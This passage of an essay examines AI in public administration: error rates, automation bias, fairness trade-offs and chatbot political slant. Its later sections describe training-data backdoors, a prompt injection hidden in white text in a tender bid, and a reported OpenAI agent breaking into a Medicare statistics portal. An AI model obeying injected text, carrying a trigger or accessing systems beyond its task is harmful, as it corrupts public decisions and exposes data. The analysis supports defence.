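Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems. The city improved some answers, limited the questions that the chatbot would take and added a warning not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. This left the checking to business owners, who had come to the chatbot because they didn't know the rules. The chatbot stayed online for almost two more years. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable", and The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) records that the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026. The city had reportedly spent nearly $600,000 on building its foundations. The case is weak evidence about current models because the chatbot dates from 2023, but it shows that a city government can keep a faulty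 system running long after reporters have published the faults.

Coglianese and Lai's comparison with human judgment implies that, because officials make mistakes too, the argument holds only if models do worse than the officials they would replace. Whether they do depends on the task, the model and the officials, so no single answer covers all public work. A fair test of the voting answers, for example, would compare them with the answers that phone staff at a county election office give to the same questions.

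If a model has the lower error rate on such a test, this simple form of the argument fails. Opponents of delegation can still argue that a model's mistakes are worse than an equal number of human ones because of how they add up and repeat.

### Long chains and shared mistakes

Many public decisions take several steps. To decide a benefit claim, a system might have to read the form, identify the applicant, find the right version of the rules, work out the household's income and check it against tax records. If a claim takes ten steps and each is 99% reliable, the chance that all ten succeed is about 90%, so almost one claim in ten contains a mistake. With 50 steps, which is not many for an AI agent, only about 61% of cases have no mistakes. To get all ten steps right 99% of the time, each one must be about 99.9% reliable.

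The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that no later step repairs an earlier one. An agent that compares its income figure with the tax record may catch its own misreading, which raises the success rate. But an early error can also make every later step wrong. People work in sequence too, but when a file passes between departments, someone new looks at it and may notice that a pensioner is listed as a student.

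Suppose an office uses a single model to decide 200,000 claims a year, and the model gets 2% of them wrong, which affects 4,000 people. A hundred officials who each handled 2,000 claims with the same error rate would also wrong 4,000 people, but their mistakes would be scattered. One official might misread payslips, another might be careless at the end of the week, and a third might be too strict with the self-employed. The model's 4,000 errors may all be of one kind. For example, they may affect every claimant who was paid for looking after a relative, because the model treats that payment as wages. If the people affected share an ethnic background or a disability, the error is also a form of bias.

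Shared mistakes remove some ordinary protections. A carer who is refused by one official may get a different answer from another, and someone may notice the inconsistency and ask which official is right. If one model handles every claim, all carers in the same position get the same refusal, so there is no inconsistency to notice. Asking a second copy of the model to review the decision will probably reproduce the mistake.

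Errors repeated by a single model are also easier to correct once someone finds them, though they do more harm if nobody does. As Caputo observed about algorithms in general, a fault is often simpler to correct in software than in a person. The office can fix the treatment of carers' payments once, find every claim it affected and run them all again, whereas retraining a hundred officials with different bad habits is slow work. People can also share an error, as they would if a faulty manual told all hundred officials to count carers' payments as wages.

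An auditor can find a repeated error without reading every file. If 4,000 of 200,000 files are wrong, a random sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If the model makes the error only for 20 people who share a rare combination of circumstances, the same sample has about a 2% chance of including any of them. The office would do better to draw some files from each unusual group, but someone has to think of the group first.

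### The invented football match

Most proposals for AI in government address these worries with a promise that a person will check the output. In Kuhmo, for example, officials may draft text with Copilot but must approve it. A case from a British police force shows what can happen when several people handle an AI's output.

On 16 October 2025 a safety advisory group convened by Birmingham City Council decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could not attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The group had relied mainly on West Midlands Police. After heavy public criticism, the police wrote a longer report for a new meeting on 24 October, where the group would, according to its chair, consider the whole issue afresh. The report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. In a letter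 to the home secretary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary traced the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot (Cooke, 2026).

The invented match did not cause the ban, which came eight days earlier, but AI may still have played a part in it. On 9 October the group's chair asked the police for a clearer rationale. Their reply the next day contained false or doubtful claims about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam the year before. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee found in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that some of these claims came from an AI search. The police did not repeat the errors in their oral briefing on 16 October, but Cooke considers that the errors would have been in the commanders' minds when they chose what to recommend.

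People also introduced errors. The report gave the number of Dutch officers on duty in Amsterdam as 5,000. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 when talking about a different match, in Paris. The chief constable, Guildford, later described the figure as a "professional assumption". The report also described Maccabi supporters throwing members of the public into the river, but Dutch police knew of one person thrown into a canal, a Maccabi supporter. Official Dutch reports that the force had already studied confirmed this. The fictitious match stands out from these errors because there was nothing to misread. Copilot supplied an opponent, a competition and a date for a match that never happened, whereas an officer who looked for it would have found no result.

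Several people had the chance to check that claim against a list of past fixtures, which would have taken minutes. The operation's second-ranking commander prepared the report, and Cooke found that the force's leadership had apparently approved it. Some of its material had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, whose head took no part in the work. The report then went to the advisory group, which the Home Affairs Committee criticised for not challenging police evidence in this case. The committee also concluded that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence".

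The senior officers also could not take the use of AI into account, because they did not know that somebody had used Copilot without authorisation. Guildford told the committee on 1 December that the match had come from "social media scraping", and on 6 January that the force did not use AI. A letter corrected this on 12 January. A rule that a person must approve every AI draft has no effect if that person thinks a colleague wrote the draft.

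Cooke attributes the one-sided evidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits a view one already holds. The force expected trouble from Maccabi's supporters, so it did little to challenge claims that made them look dangerous. AI makes this weakness more harmful because it can produce well-written support for almost any view in seconds.

### Whether a person will catch the errors

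Automation bias is a different weakness, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can coexist with the tendency Sunstein and Gaffe found, that people often prefer a human decision-maker even where an algorithm does better. Someone who dislikes the idea of a machine deciding can still approve what it produces once it is installed and they have 80 files to clear in a morning.

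Reviewers have understandable reasons to be biased toward agreeing with the model. If it is wrong on 2% of claims, a reviewer who reads each one carefully will agree with it 49 times in 50. Disagreeing also takes more work, since the reviewer has to find the rule and write down why it leads to another result, while agreeing takes a click. As the model improves, the reviewer sees fewer errors and has less reason to expect one in the next file. Improving the model can therefore make human review less effective, though the total number of mistakes may still fall.

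Time also limits human checking. Spending five minutes on each of 200,000 claims would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten full-time staff for a year. At thirty seconds each, one person could do it in a year. An office that brought in the model to save money will be tempted to allow only thirty seconds, which is long enough for a person to see whether a decision looks normal but not to check whether the model read the payslips correctly.

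A British government tool called Consult is an example of the trade-off. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* that, according to the government, Consult was used in a review of the water industry to sort more than 50,000 public responses into themes. This took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. If that was the total staff time, it comes to about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts must have checked only the themes or a selection of responses. That may be enough to tell whether the themes are sensible, but it would not reveal that the tool had filed one village's unusual complaint under the wrong heading. Ruth Fox, who directs the Hansard Society, a British research group on parliament, told Stokel-Walker that people must still check whether the themes and sentiments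 are accurate.

The people affected can also catch errors by appealing. They know their own circumstances and have a strong reason to look closely, but they need to know why they were refused. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) draws on earlier legal research to warn that automation in government agencies can produce outputs without comprehensible explanations and leave records too thin for a court to examine. A carer whose letter says only that her income is too high may assume that the office is right. If the letter lists her carer's payment as wages, she can see the mistake, and her appeal could expose the same error in the other 3,999 cases.

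An office could also start by checking every decision and reduce the checks only as results come in. Suppose a town lets an AI decide applications for residents' parking permits. An official approves each of the first 100 decisions before it takes effect, reviews the next 400 after they take effect, and then checks a weekly sample.

The early stages would protect residents and also measure the system's error rate, as long as the official checks decisions properly and someone counts the mistakes. But if the first 100 decisions contain no mistakes, the true error rate could still be 3%, because a system with that rate would get through 100 cases without a mistake about one time in 20. After 500 decisions without a mistake, the rate could still be about 0.6%. That may be good enough for parking permits. For decisions to stop someone's benefits, 0.6% of 200,000 claims is 1,200 people, so an office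 would want to check every decision for much longer before it moved to checking only a sample.

Parking permits also suit this scheme better than many other public decisions. The rules are short, and a resident who is wrongly refused will probably notice and complain, but a family wrongly refused a housing grant may never learn that it qualified. Staged checking also assumes that the system stays the same. If the vendor replaces the model after the 500th decision, the first 500 results come from a system no longer in use, and the official would have to start again with full checking.

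## Whether an AI can be a neutral decision-maker

Victor Miller's promise to move past human bias requires more than a low error rate, because a model's few mistakes can all affect the same group of people. Bias can mean that a decision-maker treats some groups worse than others. It can also mean a tendency to favour one political side's views. Or it can mean that a choice somebody made earlier, when training the model or writing its instructions, settles a question that looks open. Removing one kind of bias doesn't remove the others. For example, a model that treated every ethnic group alike could still favour lower taxes over better libraries every time.

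### Why "unbiased" has several meanings

Suppose a city uses a model to screen applications for a housing grant. Two districts have 1,000 applicants each, and 500 people in the first district and 200 in the second qualify. The model selects 500 people in the first district, 400 of whom qualify, and 200 in the second, 160 of whom qualify. In both districts, the model selects 80% of the people who qualify, and 80% of the people it selects qualify.

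The model is less even-handed than it looks, because it wrongly selects a larger share of unqualified applicants in the first district. That district has 500 unqualified applicants, and the model selects 100 of them, or 20%. The second has 800, and the model selects 40, or 5%. An unqualified applicant is therefore four times as likely to get a grant in the first district. If the model were choosing people for a fraud investigation instead, the same error rates would make an honest resident of the first district four times as likely to have officials examine their bank statements.

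Suppose engineers then cut the first district's rate to 5% without losing any qualified applicants. The model now wrongly selects only 25 people there, so 94% of its selections are right, compared with 80% in the second district. Officials would have good reason to trust a selection from the first district more, so the districts are unequal again, in a different way.

A better model would not remove this conflict unless it made almost no mistakes. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind it:

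FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where FPR is the share of unqualified people whom the model wrongly selects, p is the share of applicants who qualify, PPV is the share of selected people who qualify, and FNR is the share of qualified people whom the model misses. In the example, this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for the first district and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for the second. If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but p differs, FPR has to differ too. The exceptions are extreme, such as a model that never selects an unqualified person.

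Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for models that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions. In each group, 70% of the people who get a score of 70% should qualify, and likewise for every other score. Qualified people should get the same average score in both groups, and so should unqualified people. All three can hold only if the groups qualify at equal rates or the model predicts perfectly, and all three can nearly hold only if one of those situations is nearly true.

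The proof applies however the scores are produced, so a panel of officials faces the same limit. This undermines Miller's promise, because no decision-maker can be unbiased in every reasonable sense when groups differ. It also weakens the case for rejecting a model because it fails one test of fairness, since the official who would replace it must usually fail one too.

Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova confirmed both findings in data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in that data reoffended,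 a tool whose high-risk ratings were right equally often for both groups could not avoid some of the inequality that ProPublica found. Those percentages are open to doubt, because such tools generally count a new arrest as reoffending, and police may arrest one group more readily than another.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to deal with these problems. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation, a job caseworkers had done until then. Investigators can demand bank records and sometimes visit homes unannounced, and in more than half of cases they find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as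 their assets and whether they had received benefits before, but not on gender, nationality or age.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and had the city run tests on it. These are the results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
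| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by every measure except the share of flags that were wrong, which was higher for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications in this data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were labelled worth investigating. Differences like this bring fairness measures into conflict. The difference itself may partly reflect bias, because people's judgments determined the labels and the city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

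The city decided to equalise the share of applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that each group would face the same burden of needless investigations. Its data scientists reweighted the training data, so that justified investigations of people with non-Western nationalities counted for less and unjustified ones for more, with the opposite change for Western nationalities. The model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, and the reweighting nearly eliminated that gap. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and that full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse by comparison.

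Internal tests suggested that the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. But when the city tried it on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, though the aim was to flag fewer, and was no better at picking the right ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city had set the threshold for a flag too low, which would have been easy to fix, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Some of the bias may be due to chance, since the people wrongly flagged were only a fraction of the 1,600.

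Rutger Groot Wassink, the Amsterdam official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to caseworkers, who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, as the model had. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that going back was also a decision with bias in it. Stopping was still defensible, because a model that is no more accurate than caseworkers offers little in return for its cost and risk.

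Some opponents had never thought fairness between groups was the main issue. The Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients and advises the city, called the experiment disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why the city didn't build a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A fraud model could satisfy every fairness measure and still reflect the city's choice to look for possible overpayments rather than for eligible people who had not applied.

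### England's exam grades in 2020

Group comparisons can also hide unfairness to individuals. When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the government cancelled exams and had the regulator, Ofqual, arrange calculated grades instead. Ofqual's algorithm was a statistical formula, not a chatbot, but it determined results for hundreds of thousands of people.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains the method. Teachers gave each student a grade and ranked the students in each subject. The formula predicted how many of each grade a school should get, based on the school's past results in the subject and on how that year's students had done in earlier exams compared with previous years' students. It then assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. If the prediction for a school's chemistry class included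 no top grade, no student in the class could get one, however good their work was.

Ofqual did not use the teachers' grades directly because they would have raised the share of A-level entries with the top grade, A*, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year. Ministers had directed that overall results should stay similar to earlier years. Some schools had also graded more generously than others. The formula lowered 39.1% of the A-level grades that teachers submitted and raised about 2%.

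Where a school had few students in a subject, the statistics were too weak, so Ofqual relied more on the teachers' optimistic grades. This probably helped private schools, which tend to have small classes. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools, 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further-education colleges, though Ofqual notes that such changes also vary between school types in a normal year.

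Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the regulators had tested whether gaps between groups had widened and found that they had not. By this standard, a formula that carries existing inequality forward unchanged is unbiased. This may be sensible for a regulator trying to keep grades comparable between years, but it doesn't help the chemist at the school with poor past results.

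The public rejected the calculated grades in all four nations of the UK. In England, students instead got their teacher's grade wherever it was higher, according to *Grading gaps in summer 2020*. This helped the students whom the formula had marked down but brought back the advantage of attending a school that graded generously. It also changed the relationship between students' backgrounds and their results. FE News' *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* reports that the calculated grades would have kept that relationship closer to that of previous years. Whether this favours the formula depends on whether one thinks the earlier pattern was fair.

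### Which way chatbots lean

Miller expected VIC to lean a little left, but also described its politics to Thier as "pretty pragmatic and centrist". Most studies of models from the past few years have found that they lean left, though researchers disagree about what the measurements mean.

One way to test whether an AI is neutral is to ask the public. Andrew Hall of Stanford and two colleagues gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, Stanford Graduate School of Business reports. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), and telling a model to be neutral made its answers seem less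 slanted. The ratings measure how slanted an answer seems to people, so an accurate answer that one party dislikes could count as slanted.

Another approach is to give models the questionnaires that researchers use on people, but the results depend heavily on who seems to be asking. For *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the researchers added a sentence identifying the asker as a conservative Republican. It changed much less, rising to 85–93%, when the asker was identified as a progressive Democrat.

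Törnberg and Schimmel attribute the left lean to models adapting their answers to the user they infer from the prompt. When asked what the person behind a question wanted to hear, with no cues about who that person was, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time. The models do lean left under ordinary test conditions, but the test doesn't measure a fixed opinion. A mayor who tells a chatbot about their politics may therefore get their own views back as advice. If residents use the chatbot directly, two people with the same complaint could get different answers because one of them mentioned a party.

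The wording of the question matters even if nobody mentions politics. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight small and medium-sized open-weight models the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 statements to agree or disagree with. They tested each model with 300 set-ups, varying things such as the instructions, the order of the options and the language (14 in total). Most models scored as left-wing and libertarian on average, but the scores changed considerably with the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format. A study that used only one set-up could therefore have given the same model a different political position.

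Debevc and colleagues also show that a score in the centre is weak evidence of moderation. When the order of the options varies, a model that answers at random scores at the centre on average, as a model with balanced views would. So a vendor that advertises a centrist score for its model may only have shown that the model's answers depended little on the questions. The centre of the test also doesn't mark the average opinion of any electorate.

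### Choices made by developers and users

Political slant also differs between developers. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in political role-play and found that seven leaned clearly left. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was slightly right of centre on average, but not by a statistically significant amount. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models on 24 political issues. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, consistently supported the Chinese government's positions, while the others mostly opposed them. A city that picks a vendor on price may therefore also be picking a political outlook without knowing it.

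Hall argues in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that, for now, technology executives are left to decide the ideological direction of their models. Some of a model's political slant may be unintended, though that may not matter to a town council that has to live with the result. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* found that changing the language of the question shifted a model's position more than any other method tested, which suggests that some of the slant comes from the training text.

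The person who sets up the chatbot also makes choices. Miller, who built VIC, said it prioritised transparency, openness and prosperity for Cheyenne. Thier noticed that these priorities closely resembled Miller's own and asked why he didn't run himself. Miller replied that he was just as much part of the problem. But whoever writes a chatbot's instructions can pass on their own priorities, and the chatbot may then present them as the conclusions of an impartial machine. Few voters would object to transparency or prosperity, but a rule that put prosperity first would favour a new warehouse over neighbours who want quiet.

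### Whether a model's bias is easier to correct

Supporters of AI government can accept all this and extend Caputo's point about software faults to bias, arguing that it is at least easier to measure and correct in a model than in an official. This is a good argument. Debevc and colleagues could give each model 300 versions of the same test, whereas a planning officer asked to judge one file 300 times would remember the earlier attempts. An office can change only the surname on an application and see whether the model's decision changes. Before its pilot, Amsterdam ran nearly a year of past applications through Smart Check without affecting the applicants. The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, but the ethical-AI consultant Jiahao Chen told the reporters that nobody had tried to correct it systematically. A promised report on human bias in the welfare process has been delayed several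 times.

The reply works best for decisions that an office makes often, in similar cases, where someone can later check whether the answer was right. Even then, people have to choose a measure of fairness and keep measuring, because a correction that works on last year's applicants may fail on this year's, as it did in Amsterdam. They also need the right data. A city finds out whether a flag was justified by investigating, but it seldom investigates people the model cleared, so it learns much less about the errors in that group. Amsterdam also needed records of applicants' nationality to test for bias, even though the model didn't use them.

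The reply is much weaker for political slant, because correcting it requires choosing a target. Engineers could adjust a chatbot for Cheyenne until its answers matched those of the average city resident, the average American, or a point halfway between the two main parties. These targets would lead to different decisions about taxes or policing, and no measurement can show which is neutral. Telling the model to be neutral may make its answers less irritating to Republicans, as it did in Hall's study, but the answers then depend on how the model interprets "neutral."

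## Hacking, manipulation and the exposure of citizens' data

A model can misread a payslip or favour one side by accident, but people have also always tried to influence public decisions they stand to gain from, such as who wins a road contract worth millions. They can break into the computers that run an AI, corrupt the text it learns from, or send it material written to sway it. Others may only want the files it holds. Protection against one of these threats often does nothing about the rest. A strong password keeps strangers out of a city's procurement system, for instance, but it doesn't stop a company from putting manipulative text in a bid the city invited.

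### Breaking into the system

Governments have defended their computers against intruders for decades, and an AI system needs the same defences. A chatbot also gives intruders something new to change, because its standing instructions are ordinary sentences. An intruder who added one about favouring companies with local experience could shift every later award without touching the program, and each award would still come with plausible reasons. An intruder could also do harm by stopping the system from working, even without reading or changing anything.

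AI systems can now carry out hacks themselves. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September and said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

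### Poisoned training text

Much of a model's training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents there in the hope that a developer will train on them. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. A city could test such a model on a thousand old cases and find nothing wrong because none of them contained the trigger.

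Earlier research assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text. That would make large models fairly safe in practice, because even 0.1% of their training text is an enormous number of documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase just before gibberish.

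With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which didn't protect them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

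A government should not read too much into this. A model that produces gibberish when triggered could disrupt an office, but it would not help a bidder win a contract. In another experiment, closer to a corrupt decision, Souly and colleagues gave a smaller model, Llama 3.1, extra training in refusing harmful requests and slipped in examples that taught it to comply when a trigger followed the request. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the total. But none of the experiments tried to make a model prefer one bidder to another, and the leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened one of the backdoors.

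Poisoning may be more practical if a city gives a model extra training on its own past decisions. That collection is small, and an outside contractor could help prepare it. An attacker would then need to get a few hundred files past one office instead of hoping that a developer collects the right web pages. Souly and colleagues note that researchers know less about how feasible this is than about planting text on the web.

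### A bid that speaks to the judge

Sending a model a misleading document takes much less effort than poisoning the model. Suppose three companies bid to resurface a city's road. The city's software combines the three bids with instructions to score each one for price, quality and delivery time, and the model continues this text with a table of scores. The third bid contains a sentence, in white letters on a white page, stating that the evaluation is over and that this company earned full marks. An official who opens the file won't see the sentence, but the model processes it like the rest of the text and may give the company full marks.

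Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that the model takes as an instruction. An official who found such a sentence in a company's bid would probably report the company, because officials know that their orders come from the city. The model has only the text to go on, and nothing about a token marks it as coming from the city or from a bidder.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the public and government on computer security, published guidance on prompt injection in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, compares it with an older weakness of websites, where a visitor could type a database command into a box meant for a name and the database would run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the database their command separately from the visitor's text, so that it never treats the text as a command. A language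 model has no separate channel for commands, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have as thorough a fix.

Developers can make prompt injection less likely to succeed by training a model to prioritize its operator's instructions, or by putting markers around the bids to show that they are only data. A filter that blocks known phrases is weaker, because an attacker can keep rewording the message. David C warns buyers to distrust any product whose maker promises to "stop" prompt injection, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

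The guidance puts more weight on limiting what a misled model can do. Among other things, it recommends that a model reading material from some party should have no more power than that party. A bidder can't award the contract, so under this rule a model that reads bids shouldn't be able to either. The model could still score bids for an official to consider.

Even so, the rule works less well for a tender than for an assistant that reads email. An email assistant does harm when it sends or deletes something, so its owner can take those functions away. In the tender, the score itself does the harm, and the city can't remove the scoring without giving up the reason for using the model. But the city can compare prices with ordinary software and have the model score each bid in a separate session, so that a message in one bid can't lower another's marks. An official can also read the top bid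 in full, with any hidden text made visible, before signing.

A company can influence the scores without hiding anything. If it knows or guesses which model the city uses, it can buy access to the same model, score 50 drafts of its bid, and submit the one that does best. The winning draft may describe the work more clearly, which would benefit everyone, or it may just use phrases that tend to raise the model's scores. Companies already write bids to please committees, but they can't test 50 drafts on the committee first. The city could make this testing harder by keeping its exact instructions to the model secret, but then honest bidders would know less about how the city will judge their offers.

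### Flooding a public consultation

Public consultations are even easier to influence, because anyone may write in and officials are supposed to read what they get. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, considered rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. The board usually gets a handful of comments on an item, but more than 20,000 emails against the rules came through CiviClick, which sells AI-powered tools for advocacy campaigns, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The board rejected the rules seven to five.

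Agency staff became suspicious and contacted roughly 175 of the senders. Only five replied, and three of them said they had sent nothing. Five replies are too few to show how many of the emails were false. Planning Magazine reports that the agency never definitively concluded that AI had written them, and it is not clear how the campaign used CiviClick's AI tools. Insiders told the reporters that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. But the consultant behind the campaign pointed out that almost 40 local governments had also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court.

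Organised letter-writing is much older than chatbots, and it is lawful as long as the people whose names appear have agreed. AI makes it harder for officials to recognise. ACUS's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021) describes earlier mass mailings as largely repeated text, with some messages arriving hundreds of thousands of times. Software can group identical letters in minutes. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in 2026 that the federal tax agency has such software but seldom uses it. The agency received 44,821 comments on a proposed rule about digital assets, and some commenters said they had written theirs with AI. Tax officials told the auditors that AI words each comment differently even when people make the same point, and that they have no way to identify such comments.

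A bill in the US House of Representatives (2026) would require agencies that publish only one copy of a mass comment to state how many identical or "substantively identical" comments it represents. If AI has worded every letter differently, someone must decide which ones are the same in substance, and that decision determines whether the letters appear to come from 20,000 people or one campaign. The Californian agency is considering checking that each sender is human. This would stop invented senders, but it wouldn't show who wrote the letter, and it could deter people who have reason to stay anonymous.

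An office can use AI to read every comment, but what it asks the model to report affects how easily the results can be manipulated. If the model reports that 95% of respondents oppose a rule, whoever pays for the most letters can move that figure. If the model lists each distinct argument once, the 20,000th letter about the cost of a new furnace adds nothing. American law already points towards the second approach, since agencies must consider the relevant points that people raise, and GAO reports that their legal duty doesn't depend on the number of comments. A flood of letters would still make it harder to find the one from someone with an unusual heating system, and some people who commented on the digital assets rule worried that AI-written submissions would drown out their own.

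### One model or many officials

One argument against letting a single model decide everything is that it gives attackers a single target. Suppose the same model awards road contracts for all 300 towns in a country. Anyone who finds wording that sways it in one town can use that wording in the other 299. A low error rate on honest bids is a poor guide to how the model will handle bids written to cause errors. If mistakes are random, a 1% error rate means about one bad award in a hundred, but a dishonest company would look for the kind of bid that falls within that 1% and submit nothing else.

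People also take bribes, which is why Albania's government promoted Diella as a way to keep corruption out of tenders. They fall for lies too. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that data breaches from malicious or criminal acts at the agency, which runs Medicare, rose from seven in 2022–23 to 82 in 2024–25. In most of them, customers had given their sign-in details to someone posing as the agency.

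The reply is strong for a single decision but weaker for many. To rig contracts in 50 towns by bribery, a company has to approach and pay at least 50 officials. If each has a 5% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. Bribery on that scale is therefore expensive and risky, though a company can lower the risk if it knows which officials are already corrupt. If the towns all use one national model, trying to manipulate it a 50th time adds almost nothing to the company's costs, and the system raises no alarm unless someone has set it up to do so.

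However, manipulating a model can be easier to detect than bribing an official, because a manipulated bid stays in the archive under the company's name, while a cash bribe leaves no record at the town hall. An auditor who finds one hidden sentence can search every other bid in the country for it the same afternoon. David C also expects attackers to need several attempts to succeed, and recommends logging enough to notice the failures. Logging helps less if the company has practised on its own copy of the model, because officials cannot see those failures.

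Bribery also doesn't disappear when an AI takes over the scoring, because somebody still writes its instructions, approves updates and controls the log. A company that would have had to bribe 50 officials may need to bribe only the administrator who can change one line of the AI's instructions, and on the same assumption the risk of being reported falls from 92% to 5%. The tender-rigging allegations against former leaders of the agency that built Diella are unproven, but they show why this worry is plausible.

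The single-target argument is therefore mainly an argument against concentration. It applies to any arrangement in which one weak point exposes the whole system, including a national database or a procurement office whose director has complete control. A government can reduce the danger by requiring two people to approve each change to the instructions, keeping the log at a separate institution and letting towns choose different models. Different models may still share some weaknesses, since developers train them on much of the same text. Dividing the system further also reduces the savings from sharing one.

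### Where a citizen's file goes

Suppose a woman in a Dutch town asks the council for help with her debts. Her file contains payslips, a letter from her doctor and her children's names. A caseworker pastes all of it into a chatbot and asks for a one-page summary.

The whole file, including the pages unrelated to her debts, then goes from the town hall to computers that the vendor owns or rents. Writing the summary doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model itself retains nothing about her. But the service around it may store the conversation so that the caseworker can return to it, along with further records for tracing faults and misuse. Depending on the terms of the account, the vendor may also train later models on the conversation. Models sometimes reproduce pieces of their training text, so in that case part of her file could in principle appear in an answer to a stranger.

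The town may also create a copy itself. The British guidance suggests that organisations log a model's full input and output to catch prompt injection. That is sensible for a tender, but here it also puts a doctor's letter in a security log, where technicians with no part in her case could read it. The town has to decide who may open the log and when to delete it. Deleting it sooner protects her privacy but makes an attack harder to investigate.

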